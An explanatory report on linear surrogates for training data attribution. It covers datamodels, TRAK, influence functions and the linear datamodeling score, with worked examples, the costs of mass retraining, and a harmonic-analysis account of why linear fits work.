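# Linear surrogates for training data attribution: datamodels, TRAK and the limits of adding up effects

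## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to its training examples?

Training data attribution is the study of how training examples affect a machine learning model's outputs. An attribution method gives each training example an attribution score for its effect on a chosen output. Researchers have used these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, debug models and put a price on data. A linear surrogate, one of the simplest approaches, predicts the output by adding up a fixed positive or negative amount for each training example. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted linear surrogates to the outputs of hundreds of thousands of trained networks. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) approximated these surrogates using only a handful of trained networks.

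Attributing a model's output to its training examples involves asking how the output would change if the training set had been different. In a talk on their work, Ilyas and colleagues showed a photograph that an image classifier labelled "boat" with 71% confidence. Retraining without nine particular images changed the label to "airplane", even though the photograph and the training procedure stayed the same. An attribution method should let us identify such images without having to try removing them.

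Retraining means training a new model from scratch on a chosen subset of the training set, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. If the full training set S has n examples, an inclusion vector is a list of n zeros and ones that records which examples are in the subset, but not what they look like. With five examples, the subset made of the first, third and fourth has the inclusion vector (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The model output is one chosen number measured on one fixed target image. Training and testing together define a function f that takes a subset S′ and returns that number. Knowing f in full would require its value for every subset. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and the number of possible subsets has about 15,000 digits.

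The choice of number matters because a bare 0 or 1 for whether the classifier gets the target right discards the classifier's confidence and suits a least-squares fit badly. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues use a margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, which is positive when the classifier is right. Park and colleagues use a similar quantity, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. It is about 0.9 when p is 71% and about 4.6 when p is 99%. The two definitions agree for two classes but can differ for ten. If the correct class gets 40% and the other nine share the rest evenly, the classifier is right and the margin is positive, but log(p/(1 − p)) is about −0.4.

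### Removing one example, and the trouble with seeds

The simplest change to a training set S is to drop one example. The leave-one-out effect is the change in the model's output f after retraining without that example. Papers differ on its sign. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) writes it as f(S) − f(S without the example), so a positive effect means the example's presence raises the output. This report uses the same convention.

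Measuring the effect of removing each training example takes one retraining per example. Ilyas and colleagues cut the time to train a small CIFAR-10 network on half the data to 17 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, one run for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples would still take almost ten days, and each run would give only one noisy measurement.

The noise comes from training itself. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, list the usual sources: random initial parameters, the random order of examples in batches, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Changing the seed gives a different model from the same data, so f(S′) is a random variable, and each training run is one draw from it. The leave-one-out effect is also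 noisy. Experiments in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) showed that the true effect, measured by retraining, varies with initialisation and batch composition. The remedy is to average over seeds, which takes many training runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on large-scale attribution, checking just 50 training examples for the small language model GPT2-small took 2,550 runs: for each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing one example.

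How much of the variation is noise depends heavily on the task. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on random subsets and compared the variance caused by seeds with the variance of the seed-averaged output across subsets. For a small image network (ResNet-9) on CIFAR-10, the median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43, so at the median, seeds caused more than three quarters of the variation between single runs. The ratio was 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

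Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, spell out what this means for prediction. Suppose a predictor $\hat f$ depends only on the data. Its expected squared error over seeds splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first term, which is zero when the predictor equals the average output, but no method can reduce the variance. The usual target is therefore the average of f over seeds, which both datamodels and TRAK try to predict. This average doesn't capture how much the retrained models differ from each other. In a toy regression from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one point changes the average prediction only modestly but makes the retrained models disagree far more. Ilyas and Engstrom themselves prefer a different target, which is how one particular model would have turned out if the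 data had changed and the seed had not.

### Influence functions

Long before deep learning, statisticians had a way to approximate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method uses calculus to find how the trained parameters would shift if an example's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount, then extrapolates from that shift to the effect of removing the example entirely.

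The calculation needs two objects. A gradient is a list with one entry per model parameter, each entry giving how fast some number changes as that parameter increases slightly. The Hessian, H, is a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. The influence function estimate for training example $z_i$, with training loss $L(z_i)$, is then

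$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i) \;\approx\; f(S) - f(S \text{ without } z_i)$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the target's output. It is easiest to read from the right. The training example's gradient shows which way that example pulls on the parameters. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns the pull into an actual movement: where the loss is nearly flat the parameters slide a long way, and where it is steep they hardly budge, because the other examples would suffer. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. The target gradient then converts the movement into a change in the output. The minus sign appears because training moves parameters downhill, against the gradient. Many papers drop it, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain the difference: with the sign the formula describes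 giving an example more weight, and without it, taking the example away. The factor 1/n often goes too, since it has no effect on rankings.

A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation. Fitting the parameter to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares gives their mean, 4. If the output is the parameter itself, removing the 10 changes it from 4 to 2.5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 is 1.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 and the gradient at the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives an estimate of 6/5 = 1.2. The estimate is too low because it divides by n where the true effect divides by n − 1, a difference that would be negligible with 50,000 numbers.

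The gap is much harder to dismiss for neural networks. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Regularised logistic regression satisfies the first condition and comes close enough to the second, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for a logistic model trained on handwritten digits. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed that influence estimates for networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly, and they found that most of the mismatch arises because the two measure different things. The formula describes a small adjustment near the current parameters, while retraining starts from new random parameters and may reach very different ones. The Hessian is also too large to use directly.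 A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so everyone approximates it, and TRAK's compressed gradients are one way to do so.

### From scores to predictions

A surrogate model is a simple function that someone fits to imitate an expensive one. Here the expensive function is f, with a full retraining inside every evaluation. A linear datamodel imitates it with a constant plus one weight for each example present:

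$$g(S') = b + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

The weights come from a regression on the outputs of many retrained models. With these weights, predicting the output for a new subset takes one addition per example.

The formula makes the strong assumption of additivity, which means that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' separate effects. This assumption fails even for the mean of the five numbers listed above. Removing the 4 leaves the mean at 4, an effect of 0, and removing the 10 lowers it to 2.5, an effect of 1.5. Removing both lowers the mean to 2, an effect of 2 instead of the 1.5 expected under additivity.

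Park and colleagues observe that the vast majority of attribution methods are additive, even if they weren't presented that way. Datamodels are additive by design. Influence functions are additive because they use a first-order approximation, which is linear in the weights of the examples, so the estimated effects of several small changes add up, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also points out. Additivity allows otherwise very different methods to be tested in the same way. The scores τ from any method can be summed over the examples in a subset to give a prediction about the model trained on that subset, and anyone with enough computing power can train that model to check the prediction.

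### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues turned that check into a metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has since become standard in the field. For one target example, it works as follows.

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction α of the examples.
2. Retrain on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the model outputs on the target.
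3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the averaged outputs and the sums.

The Spearman correlation compares orderings. It is 1 if both lists put the subsets in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A method's LDS on a test set is its average LDS over the target examples.

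Suppose a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 for the margin on a target image. With α = 0.5, we draw four subsets of two examples each. The retrained margins in this table are invented.

| Subset | Inclusion vector | Sum of scores | Rank | Average margin after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
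| B, C | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| A, D | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| C, D | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

The method puts two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order, so the rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. For N subsets without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus six times that sum divided by N(N² − 1), which for N = 4 gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. None of the summed scores is close to the margin it predicts, but this doesn't affect the LDS because it depends only on rank order. Adding a constant to every prediction, or multiplying all the scores by ten, would leave the LDS at 0.8. This is why the surrogate's constant b can be dropped, but it also means the LDS misses some real errors.

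Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each. They could reuse these 500 models for all 2,000 target examples, because a single model can produce an output for every target.

Averages over five seeds are still noisy, and the noise pulls the score towards zero. Vary and colleagues estimate this effect with a correction from Spearman. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance and R is the number of seeds per subset, the noise multiplies the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by $1/\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$. At their median λ for CIFAR-10, 3.43, a method that predicted the true averages perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five seeds and 0.48 with one. Rank correlations are slightly lower. On QNLI the five-seed ceiling is about 0.98, so the same LDS can be a much better result on CIFAR-10 than on QNLI.

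## How is a linear datamodel fitted, and how well does it predict retrained networks?

Fitting a linear datamodel is a regression in which each data point requires a full training run. The input is the inclusion vector of a subset, the response is the margin on one target image, and the unknowns are the constant b and the n weights. Ilyas and colleagues ran such regressions for CIFAR-10 and Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite photographs that the classifier has to label by land use, such as port or arena. Their version of FMoW has 62 classes, 21,404 training images and 3,138 test images. It is much harder than CIFAR-10. With all the training data, their networks reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only 34% on FMoW.

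### The regression

Ilyas and colleagues chose a subset uniformly at random from all those containing a fixed fraction α of the training set. They trained a network from scratch on the subset, measured its margin on every image they wanted to explain, and repeated this for a total of m subsets. They didn't need to keep the networks, because the regression uses only a table of inclusion vectors and a table of margins on the target images, each with one row per network.

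Every target then gets its own regression. If $S_j$ is the j-th subset and $f(S_j)$ the margin of the network trained on it, the constant and the weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i-f(S_j)\Big)^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

The first part is the average squared error of the predictions, and the second is an L1 penalty, which is β times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Regression with this penalty is called the LASSO. It sets many weights to exactly zero, because a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty.

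The penalty reflects an assumption that the prediction on one photograph of a boat depends on only some of the 50,000 training images. The other choices are mostly matters of convenience. Ilyas and colleagues chose a linear function because it is simple, and admitted that they had very little justification for expecting it to work. They chose the margin because its variation between training runs is close to a normal distribution, which suits least squares. With random subsets, the presence of one image carries almost no information about the presence of another, so the regression can separate their effects. Ilyas and colleagues suggest, though, that choosing later subsets based on earlier results might require fewer networks.

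To choose β, they held out 50,000 of the networks and fitted the regression on the rest at 100 values of β spanning a factor of 100. For each target, they chose the value with the lowest error on the held-out networks, then refitted the weights on all m networks.

Without the penalty (β = 0), a regression on 300,000 networks predicted new subsets worse than a regression on 10,000 networks with the best β. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Ordinary least squares with n unknowns and m observations adds an error of about n/(m − n) times the noise variance, which is a fifth of the noise variance for 50,000 weights and 300,000 networks. At the median noise level that Vary and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10, the variance of the signal to be predicted is only 0.29 times the noise variance, so estimation error would cancel about two thirds of the benefit of using a datamodel.

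As with the LDS, all the targets share one pool of networks. From the same CIFAR-10 networks, Ilyas and colleagues fitted 10,000 datamodels for the test images and 50,000 for the training images. Because of this sharing, the datamodels of similar targets have correlated errors, since a network that happens to do unusually well on one picture of a dog will tend to do well on other pictures of dogs too.

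When the target is itself a training image, the regression leaves out every network whose subset contained it. Those networks have already trained on the target's label, so their outputs on it aren't comparable to those of the other networks. Excluding them discards half the pool at α = 0.5 and three quarters at α = 0.75.

### What it costs

Ilyas and colleagues trained almost four million networks in total, with separate pools for different values of α.

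| α | CIFAR-10 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW networks | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | 71.6% | none | none |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 81.6% | 375,000 | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 89.6% | 150,000 | 26.0% |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 91.8% | 300,000 | 31.2% |

To estimate an image's effect, the regression needs plenty of subsets with it and plenty without it. For each image, the rarer of the two cases occurs 150,000 times in every CIFAR-10 pool and 75,000 times in every FMoW pool. In CIFAR-10, for example, an image is present in a tenth of the 1.5 million subsets at α = 0.1 and absent from a quarter of the 600,000 at α = 0.75. Although the α = 0.1 pool has more networks than the α = 0.5 pool, the total amount of training is about the same because each network trains on a fifth as many images.

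A machine with eight A100 GPUs could train 40,000 of the half-data CIFAR-10 networks per day, so training that pool would take one such machine about a week. This speed is only possible because the networks are tiny by current standards and the training code was heavily optimised.

The table of inclusion vectors for α = 0.5 is about 60 gigabytes, and standard LASSO packages either ran out of memory or failed to finish the regressions in reasonable time. An existing GPU solver finished but needed several GPU-hours per target, which would have added up to years of GPU time for the CIFAR-10 test set. Ilyas and colleagues rewrote that solver to solve for all the test images in one pass.

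An older, simpler estimator takes the average output over the subsets that contain a training image and subtracts the average over the subsets that don't. Ilyas and colleagues compared this difference of means with their own method by computing, for each CIFAR-10 test image, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. With 25,000 networks and a right-or-wrong output, the difference of means had an average correlation of 0.028. Using 100,000 networks raised this to 0.053, and then switching to margins raised it to 0.213. Replacing the difference of means with the LASSO, on the same 100,000 networks, raised it to 0.320. Quadrupling the number of networks therefore helped much less than changing the output or the estimator, although the datamodels' error only levelled off with far more networks than earlier studies had used.

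### Predicting new random subsets

The most direct test is to retrain networks on new subsets of the same size and compare their outputs with the datamodel's predictions. For CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues trained 100 networks on each new subset and averaged their margins to estimate the expected output. The Pearson correlation between these averages and the predictions was above 0.99.

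This correlation of more than 0.99 pools all the targets, so it can overstate how well the datamodel predicts the effect of changing the training subset on a single target. Some photographs have a high margin whatever the subset and others have a low one, so a predictor that always gave each target's own average would already correlate well with the outcomes. If the seed noise in these networks was near the median that Vary and colleagues found, the noise left after averaging 100 runs would limit the correlation for a single typical target to about 0.98, even for a perfect predictor. A value above 0.99 would then have to come partly from differences between targets.

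Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three random targets separately and found that a strong linear relationship remained within each. The score of 0.320 is a more cautious measure because it averages correlations computed one target at a time. It appears to compare predictions with single training runs, for which the maximum correlation at that noise level is about 0.48. If so, datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks reached about two thirds of that maximum. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate experiments, and the final datamodels used three times as many networks. Still, two thirds of the maximum, or somewhat more, is probably a better summary than 0.99 of how well a datamodel ranks subsets for one image.

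Seed noise also sets a minimum squared error, which extra networks can approach but not go below. Ilyas and colleagues drew this minimum as a line on their plot of error against the number of networks.

### Removing chosen images

People usually want to know what would happen if a few particular images were removed, rather than a random half of the data. This is harder to predict with a datamodel fitted at α = 0.5, because it was fitted only to training sets of 25,000 images and the new sets contain nearly 50,000. Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that accurate predictions are not guaranteed in this case.

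They tested it on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 FMoW test images. For each test image, they removed groups of between 10 and 1,280 training images and retrained, usually 20 times per group. The predicted drop in margin is the sum of the datamodel's weights for the removed images. To measure the actual drop, they needed an accurate baseline, so they averaged the margin over 10,000 networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 500 trained on all of FMoW.

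The groups came from five rules. Two took the images with the largest and the most negative datamodel weights. The other three took the images ranked highest by other methods: influence functions, distance in a network's internal representation, and TracIn, which adds up the agreement between training and target gradients at several points during training. Without these three rules, the test would cover only groups selected using the datamodel.

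Across all groups, predicted and actual drops had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, and rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94. These correlations are also pooled over targets and over group sizes that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and a wide range of effects makes a high correlation easier to reach. They are still the strongest evidence in the paper, because the networks were retrained after interventions that were not used to fit the regression.

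Ilyas and colleagues then tried to break the predictions:

- They removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10. The predictions became noisier, as one would expect if the effects of separate images don't quite add up, but the correlation stayed high.
- They removed up to 2,560 images at random from those with a weight of exactly zero. The margin hardly moved, so the zeros were not just a by-product of the penalty.
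- They removed images that influence functions or TracIn scored as most harmful to the target. The datamodel's predictions for these groups were less accurate but still informative.
- They kept the weights from the small ResNet-9 networks and retrained a different architecture, ResNet-18. The predictions carried over with some loss.

### How few images hold up a prediction?

Ilyas and colleagues used a systematic search to find the boat photograph that networks label an "airplane" when retrained without nine training images. They define the data support of a target as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify the target on average, with an average margin below zero. Finding this set exactly would require retraining on too many subsets. A linear datamodel makes the search easy, because the images with the largest weights form the group of a given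 size with the largest predicted effect.

For each of the 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 training images, trained 20 networks each time, and interpolated to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. When they checked by retraining, removing the estimated number flipped only 67% of the targets. Removing 20% more flipped 92%, so they added 20% to all their estimates. Where the check succeeded, the result is an upper bound on the number of removals needed, because a smaller group that the datamodel missed might also flip the target.

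In the paper's summary, half the test images have a data support of fewer than 200 training images, but in its results section the figure is 250 or fewer. Both passages equate the number with 0.4% of the training set, which fits 200 but not 250. The extra 20% might account for the gap, since it would turn 200 into 240, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, even in its appendix on the search. The prediction flipped for a quarter of the test images after the removal of fewer than 100 training images, and for a fifth after the removal of fewer than 40.

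Other attribution methods can guide the same search, but they do much worse. With the best of them, flipping the predictions on a fifth of the test images required removing more than 600 training images per target, compared with 40 for datamodels. Someone relying on that method would greatly overestimate the classifier's robustness.

A shortcut that needs no retraining beyond the original pool is to add up a target's largest weights until the total exceeds the target's average margin, then count the weights used. These counts correlated strongly with the estimates from the full search.

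Mislabelling training images affects a prediction more than removing them, because it adds support for a wrong answer as well as taking away support for the right one. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues found the wrong class that networks rated highest on average, and gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights for that target. For half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough to flip the prediction.

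The weights are useful even when no training images are removed. The largest weights tend to belong to training images that look like the target, so they can help find test images that have leaked into the training set. Crowd workers compared CIFAR-10 test images with their highest-weighted training images, and for about 10% of the test images, a majority judged that a training image came from the same scene. Ilyas and colleagues also used each target's full list of weights as coordinates to cluster images whose predictions depend on similar training data. Images in the same cluster shared visible features such as pose and colour.

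### How the subset size changes the answer

The fraction α affects which removals a datamodel predicts well. Suppose a photograph of a plane has ten near-duplicates in the training set, and any one of them is enough for a confident prediction. Only subsets that lack all ten can show how much the group matters. At α = 0.5, about one subset in a thousand lacks them all, which gives around 300 such networks in a pool of 300,000. At α = 0.75, it is about one in a million, so a pool of 600,000 may well contain none, and the ten images could all end up with weights near zero. At α = 0.1, about one subset in three lacks all ten.

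Small subsets, conversely, can obscure the influence of a few crucial training images. Networks may classify an unusual photograph correctly only because of two or three such images. When nine tenths of the data is missing, the margin varies for many reasons at once, and the regression tends to spread the credit over a large group of absent images. When most of the data is present, the margin stays steady until one of the crucial images is left out, which makes them easier to identify.

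Ilyas and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation. They used linear regression in place of a neural network, with 125 training examples described by 150 yes-or-no features. Some features occurred in a tenth of the examples and others in up to half. For each feature, they removed all the examples with it and compared the true change in the predictions with a datamodel's estimate. Datamodels with a high α did best for the rare features, and those with a low α for the common ones.

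The experiments on real images don't show a single best α either. The removal results above used α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and α = 0.75 for FMoW, and the clustering of CIFAR-10 images used α = 0.2. For other values, the predictions still correlated strongly with the outcomes but were better for some kinds of removal and worse for others. A datamodel weight therefore describes an image's effect among training sets of a certain size, and an image with zero weight at one α can matter at another.

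### Cheaper datamodels, and datamodels that others can check

The main objection to fitting datamodels directly is still the amount of computation that retraining takes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes datamodels as computationally demanding. *DataMIL* (2025) describes the same problem in choosing training data for robots, where the regression requires training a new policy, the network that controls the robot, for each subset.

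One way to reduce the work of fitting a datamodel is to assign weights to groups of examples instead of individual examples, which leaves far fewer weights to estimate. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fitted datamodels over 24 groups of training data from 512 or 1,024 retrainings, with a linear datamodel as the baseline for a more flexible one. The drawback of grouping is that the weights no longer distinguish between examples in the same group.

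The retraining can also be done on a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that data influences models consistently across scale, which suggests that datamodel weights fitted to small networks could be used in place of those fitted to large ones.

For large language models, researchers have mostly dropped the regression but kept the linear form. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selected training text from about 217 million passages of web pages. Fitting a weight for each passage by mass retraining was impractical, so the paper estimated the weights with TRAK and chose the passages predicted to give the lowest loss on a few target tasks. Models trained on this selection performed as well on a broad set of benchmarks as models trained with twice the computation on randomly chosen text. This is good evidence that the weights were useful, but it doesn't show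 that each one was accurate, because a selection can be good even if many individual weights are wrong.

Checking predictions now takes fewer retrainings too. By correcting for seed noise, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed LDS with only two networks per subset, reducing the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five. A separate correction for the small number of subsets achieved the accuracy that normally takes 96 subsets with only 32.

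All of this assumes that the people computing the scores are trying to get them right. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, consider a company that pays its data suppliers in proportion to their attribution scores. The suppliers need a way to check the scores, but only the company has the resources for hundreds of thousands of training runs.

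A supplier can check a company's datamodel by retraining on random subsets of the training set and measuring the datamodel's average squared error. Estimating that error to within ε requires a number of retrainings proportional to 1/ε², regardless of the training set's size. But the supplier doesn't know the lowest error that a linear datamodel can achieve, so it can't tell whether an error of 0.22 is the best possible or whether the best is 0.022. A company could therefore halve all its scores to halve its payments, and the supplier would see only a somewhat larger error.

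The supplier needs an estimate of the lowest error that any linear datamodel could reach. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to get this without fitting the datamodel. They train networks on pairs of related subsets and multiply the two outputs from each pair. If the output is a linear function of the inclusion vector, the average product falls in a straight line as the subsets in a pair become less alike. Any curvature comes from the part of the output that no linear datamodel can capture. The number of retrainings needed is proportional to 1/ε³ and, again, doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

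Karchmer and colleagues found a way to make the company do most of that work without having to trust it:

1. The supplier sends the company a list of random subsets, each with a seed. The length of the list is proportional to 1/ε³.
2. The company trains a network on each subset and returns the networks along with its attribution scores.
3. The supplier retrains a secret random sample of the list, proportional to 1/ε² in size, and rejects everything if any network fails to match.
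4. The supplier uses the company's networks to estimate the lowest possible error, and measures the actual error of the scores with new retrainings of its own, also proportional to 1/ε² in number. It accepts the scores if the two errors are close enough.

The third step works because the company would have to falsify many networks to shift the estimate much, and the supplier's checks would then probably catch at least one. If the list has 1,000 subsets, the company returns 50 false networks and the supplier checks 100 subsets, the chance of missing all 50 is below 1%. A few false networks might go undetected, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that they can't distort the estimate by much, even if the company has unlimited computing power. The number of retrainings grows only with the logarithm of the number of targets, so checking the scores for many targets at once adds little work.

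The guarantee describes how the number of retrainings grows as ε shrinks, so the actual number depends on how small ε has to be. A datamodel with no weights always predicts the average output, and its error exceeds that of the best linear datamodel only by the variance that the best one explains. If outputs lie between −1 and 1 and that variance is 0.01, then ε has to be below 0.01 for the check to distinguish good scores from no scores. The supplier then needs more than 10,000 retrainings and the company more than a million, before any constant factors. For noisy networks like those trained on CIFAR-10, where the predictable part of the variance is small, this could easily take more computation than the original regression.

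The protocol also requires the supplier to have the training set and be able to reproduce a training run from its seed. GPUs don't always give identical results for identical runs, so in practice the supplier may have to accept networks that only match approximately. The protocol compares the scores with those of the best possible linear datamodel, so even a company that used an approximation in good faith, to save compute, could fail the check if ε is small.

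## Why does a linear function fit so well, and what do its coefficients estimate?

Ilyas and colleagues left open why a linear function fits so well, and suspected that the answer might require a better understanding of how large networks train. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, gave a partial answer that assumes almost nothing about networks. They treat training as a black box that turns an inclusion vector into a number, average over the seeds, and split the resulting function into simple parts that don't overlap.

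### Splitting the output into parts

Consider a training set with only two examples. Let a be 1 if the first example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and define b the same way for the second. Suppose the average output is 1 + 2a + b + 0.5ab. The last term is an interaction, so the two examples together add 0.5 more than the sum of what each adds alone.

Heidari and colleagues prove that every function of the inclusion vector has exactly one expansion of this kind, with a constant and a term for each example, each pair, each triple, and so on. With n examples, there are up to 2ⁿ terms, one for each subset. The expansion therefore assumes nothing about the network, and a linear datamodel fits well only if the terms for pairs and larger groups contribute little.

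Deleting those terms doesn't give the best linear fit. Without 0.5ab, the formula would be right for three subsets and 0.5 too low for the one containing both examples. If each example enters the subset with probability 0.5, the four subsets are equally likely, and least squares gives 0.875 + 2.25a + 1.25b, which is off by 0.125 on every subset.

| Subset | Output | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
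| Neither | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| a only | 3 | 3.125 | −0.125 |
| b only | 2 | 2.125 | −0.125 |
| Both | 4.5 | 4.375 | 0.125 |

The mean squared error is about 0.016 and the variance of the output is about 1.67, so the fit leaves under 1% of the variance unexplained.

To find the best fit in general, Saunshi and colleagues rewrite the expansion so that its terms are uncorrelated. They assume that each example enters the subset independently with probability α. Ilyas and colleagues fixed the subset size instead, but the difference is small: an independent half-sample of 50,000 images typically misses 25,000 by only about 110. If $x_i$ is the i-th entry of the inclusion vector, the standardised entry

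$$u_i = \frac{x_i-\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

has mean 0 and variance 1. The expansion becomes

$$f(S') = \sum_{T} c_T \prod_{i\in T} u_i$$

where T runs over all groups of training examples. The empty group contributes the constant $c_\emptyset$, which is the average output. Saunshi and colleagues call the numbers $c_T$ Fourier coefficients, because the expansion resembles the splitting of a sound into pure tones. The product of any two different terms averages to zero over random subsets, so the average of f² is the sum of all the squared coefficients. Leaving out $c_\emptyset^2$ gives the variance.

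A linear datamodel can match the constant and the single-example terms exactly. It can do nothing about the others, because they are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inclusion vector. The best linear fit therefore keeps the constant and the single-example terms, and its mean squared error is

$$B_{\ge 2} = \sum_{|T|\ge 2} c_T^2$$

For the two-example case, the coefficients are 2.625 for the constant, 1.125 for a, 0.625 for b and 0.125 for the pair. Squaring the pair's coefficient gives the error of 0.016 found above. That coefficient was 0.5 in the original formula and is smaller here because the linear terms now account for much of the interaction. An example that has a larger effect when its partner is present also has a larger effect on average, and its linear coefficient reflects that average.

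### Each weight is an average effect

Turning the standardised entries back into zeros and ones gives the datamodel weight

$$w_i = \frac{c_{\{i\}}}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S'\cup\{i\}) - f(S')\big]$$

where S′ is a random subset of the other examples. The weight is thus the effect of adding example i, averaged over the company it might keep. In the two-example case, adding a raises the output by 2 when b is absent and by 2.5 when b is present, and the average is the fitted 2.25.

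The difference of means, the older method that did worse than the LASSO on CIFAR-10, estimates the same quantity. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for α = 0.5 and right-or-wrong outputs, it agrees with the unpenalised least-squares weights up to a constant factor as the number of networks grows. The LASSO's advantage therefore comes mostly from working better with a limited number of noisy training runs.

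Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, arrived at the same average by treating each training example like a treatment in a randomised experiment, which some patients receive and others don't. They call it the average marginal effect, and they recommend also averaging over several values of α, because an example's effect may be visible only at some subset sizes. In one experiment, they poisoned a CIFAR-10 training set so that networks mislabelled a chosen test image, then measured the wrong label's score for subsets of many sizes. Randomly removing up to half the training data had no visible effect on the score, so each example's own effect was close to zero at the full training set, even though some of the examples had to be responsible for the wrong label. Their influence became visible only in subsets with 10% to 50% of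 the data.

If α is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average marginal effect is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players according to what each adds. Lin and colleagues estimate it with a single regression by rescaling the entries of each inclusion vector according to the α used to sample it.

Penalties change what the weights estimate. With unlimited networks, an L2 penalty, which is β times the sum of the squared weights, divides every weight by 1 + β/(α(1 − α)), so the ranking of the examples and the LDS don't change. The L1 penalty of the LASSO moves every weight towards zero by β/(2α(1 − α)), stopping at zero. In the two-example case with β = 0.7, the shift is 1.4, so the weight of a falls from 2.25 to 0.85 and that of b from 1.25 to 0.

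LASSO weights are therefore too small as estimates of average effects, and an example with a weight of zero can still have a modest effect. But the regression needs far fewer networks. Lin and colleagues show that if only s of the n examples have sizeable average effects, the number of networks required grows like s log n, which can be much smaller than n.

### Noise stability

Nothing so far guarantees that $B_{\ge2}$ is small for a real network. Saunshi and colleagues study this using noise stability, which measures the similarity between the outputs of networks trained on overlapping subsets.

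The noise stability h(ρ) is the average of the product f(S′)f(S″), where S′ is a random subset of the training data and S″ is a partly resampled copy of S′. Each training example keeps its status from S′, in or out, with probability ρ. Otherwise it is redrawn, and is included in S″ with probability α. The two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0.

The standardised entries of one example in the two subsets have correlation ρ. A term with j examples multiplies j independent entries, so its contribution shrinks by a factor of ρ to the power j:

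$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + B_3\rho^3 + \cdots$$

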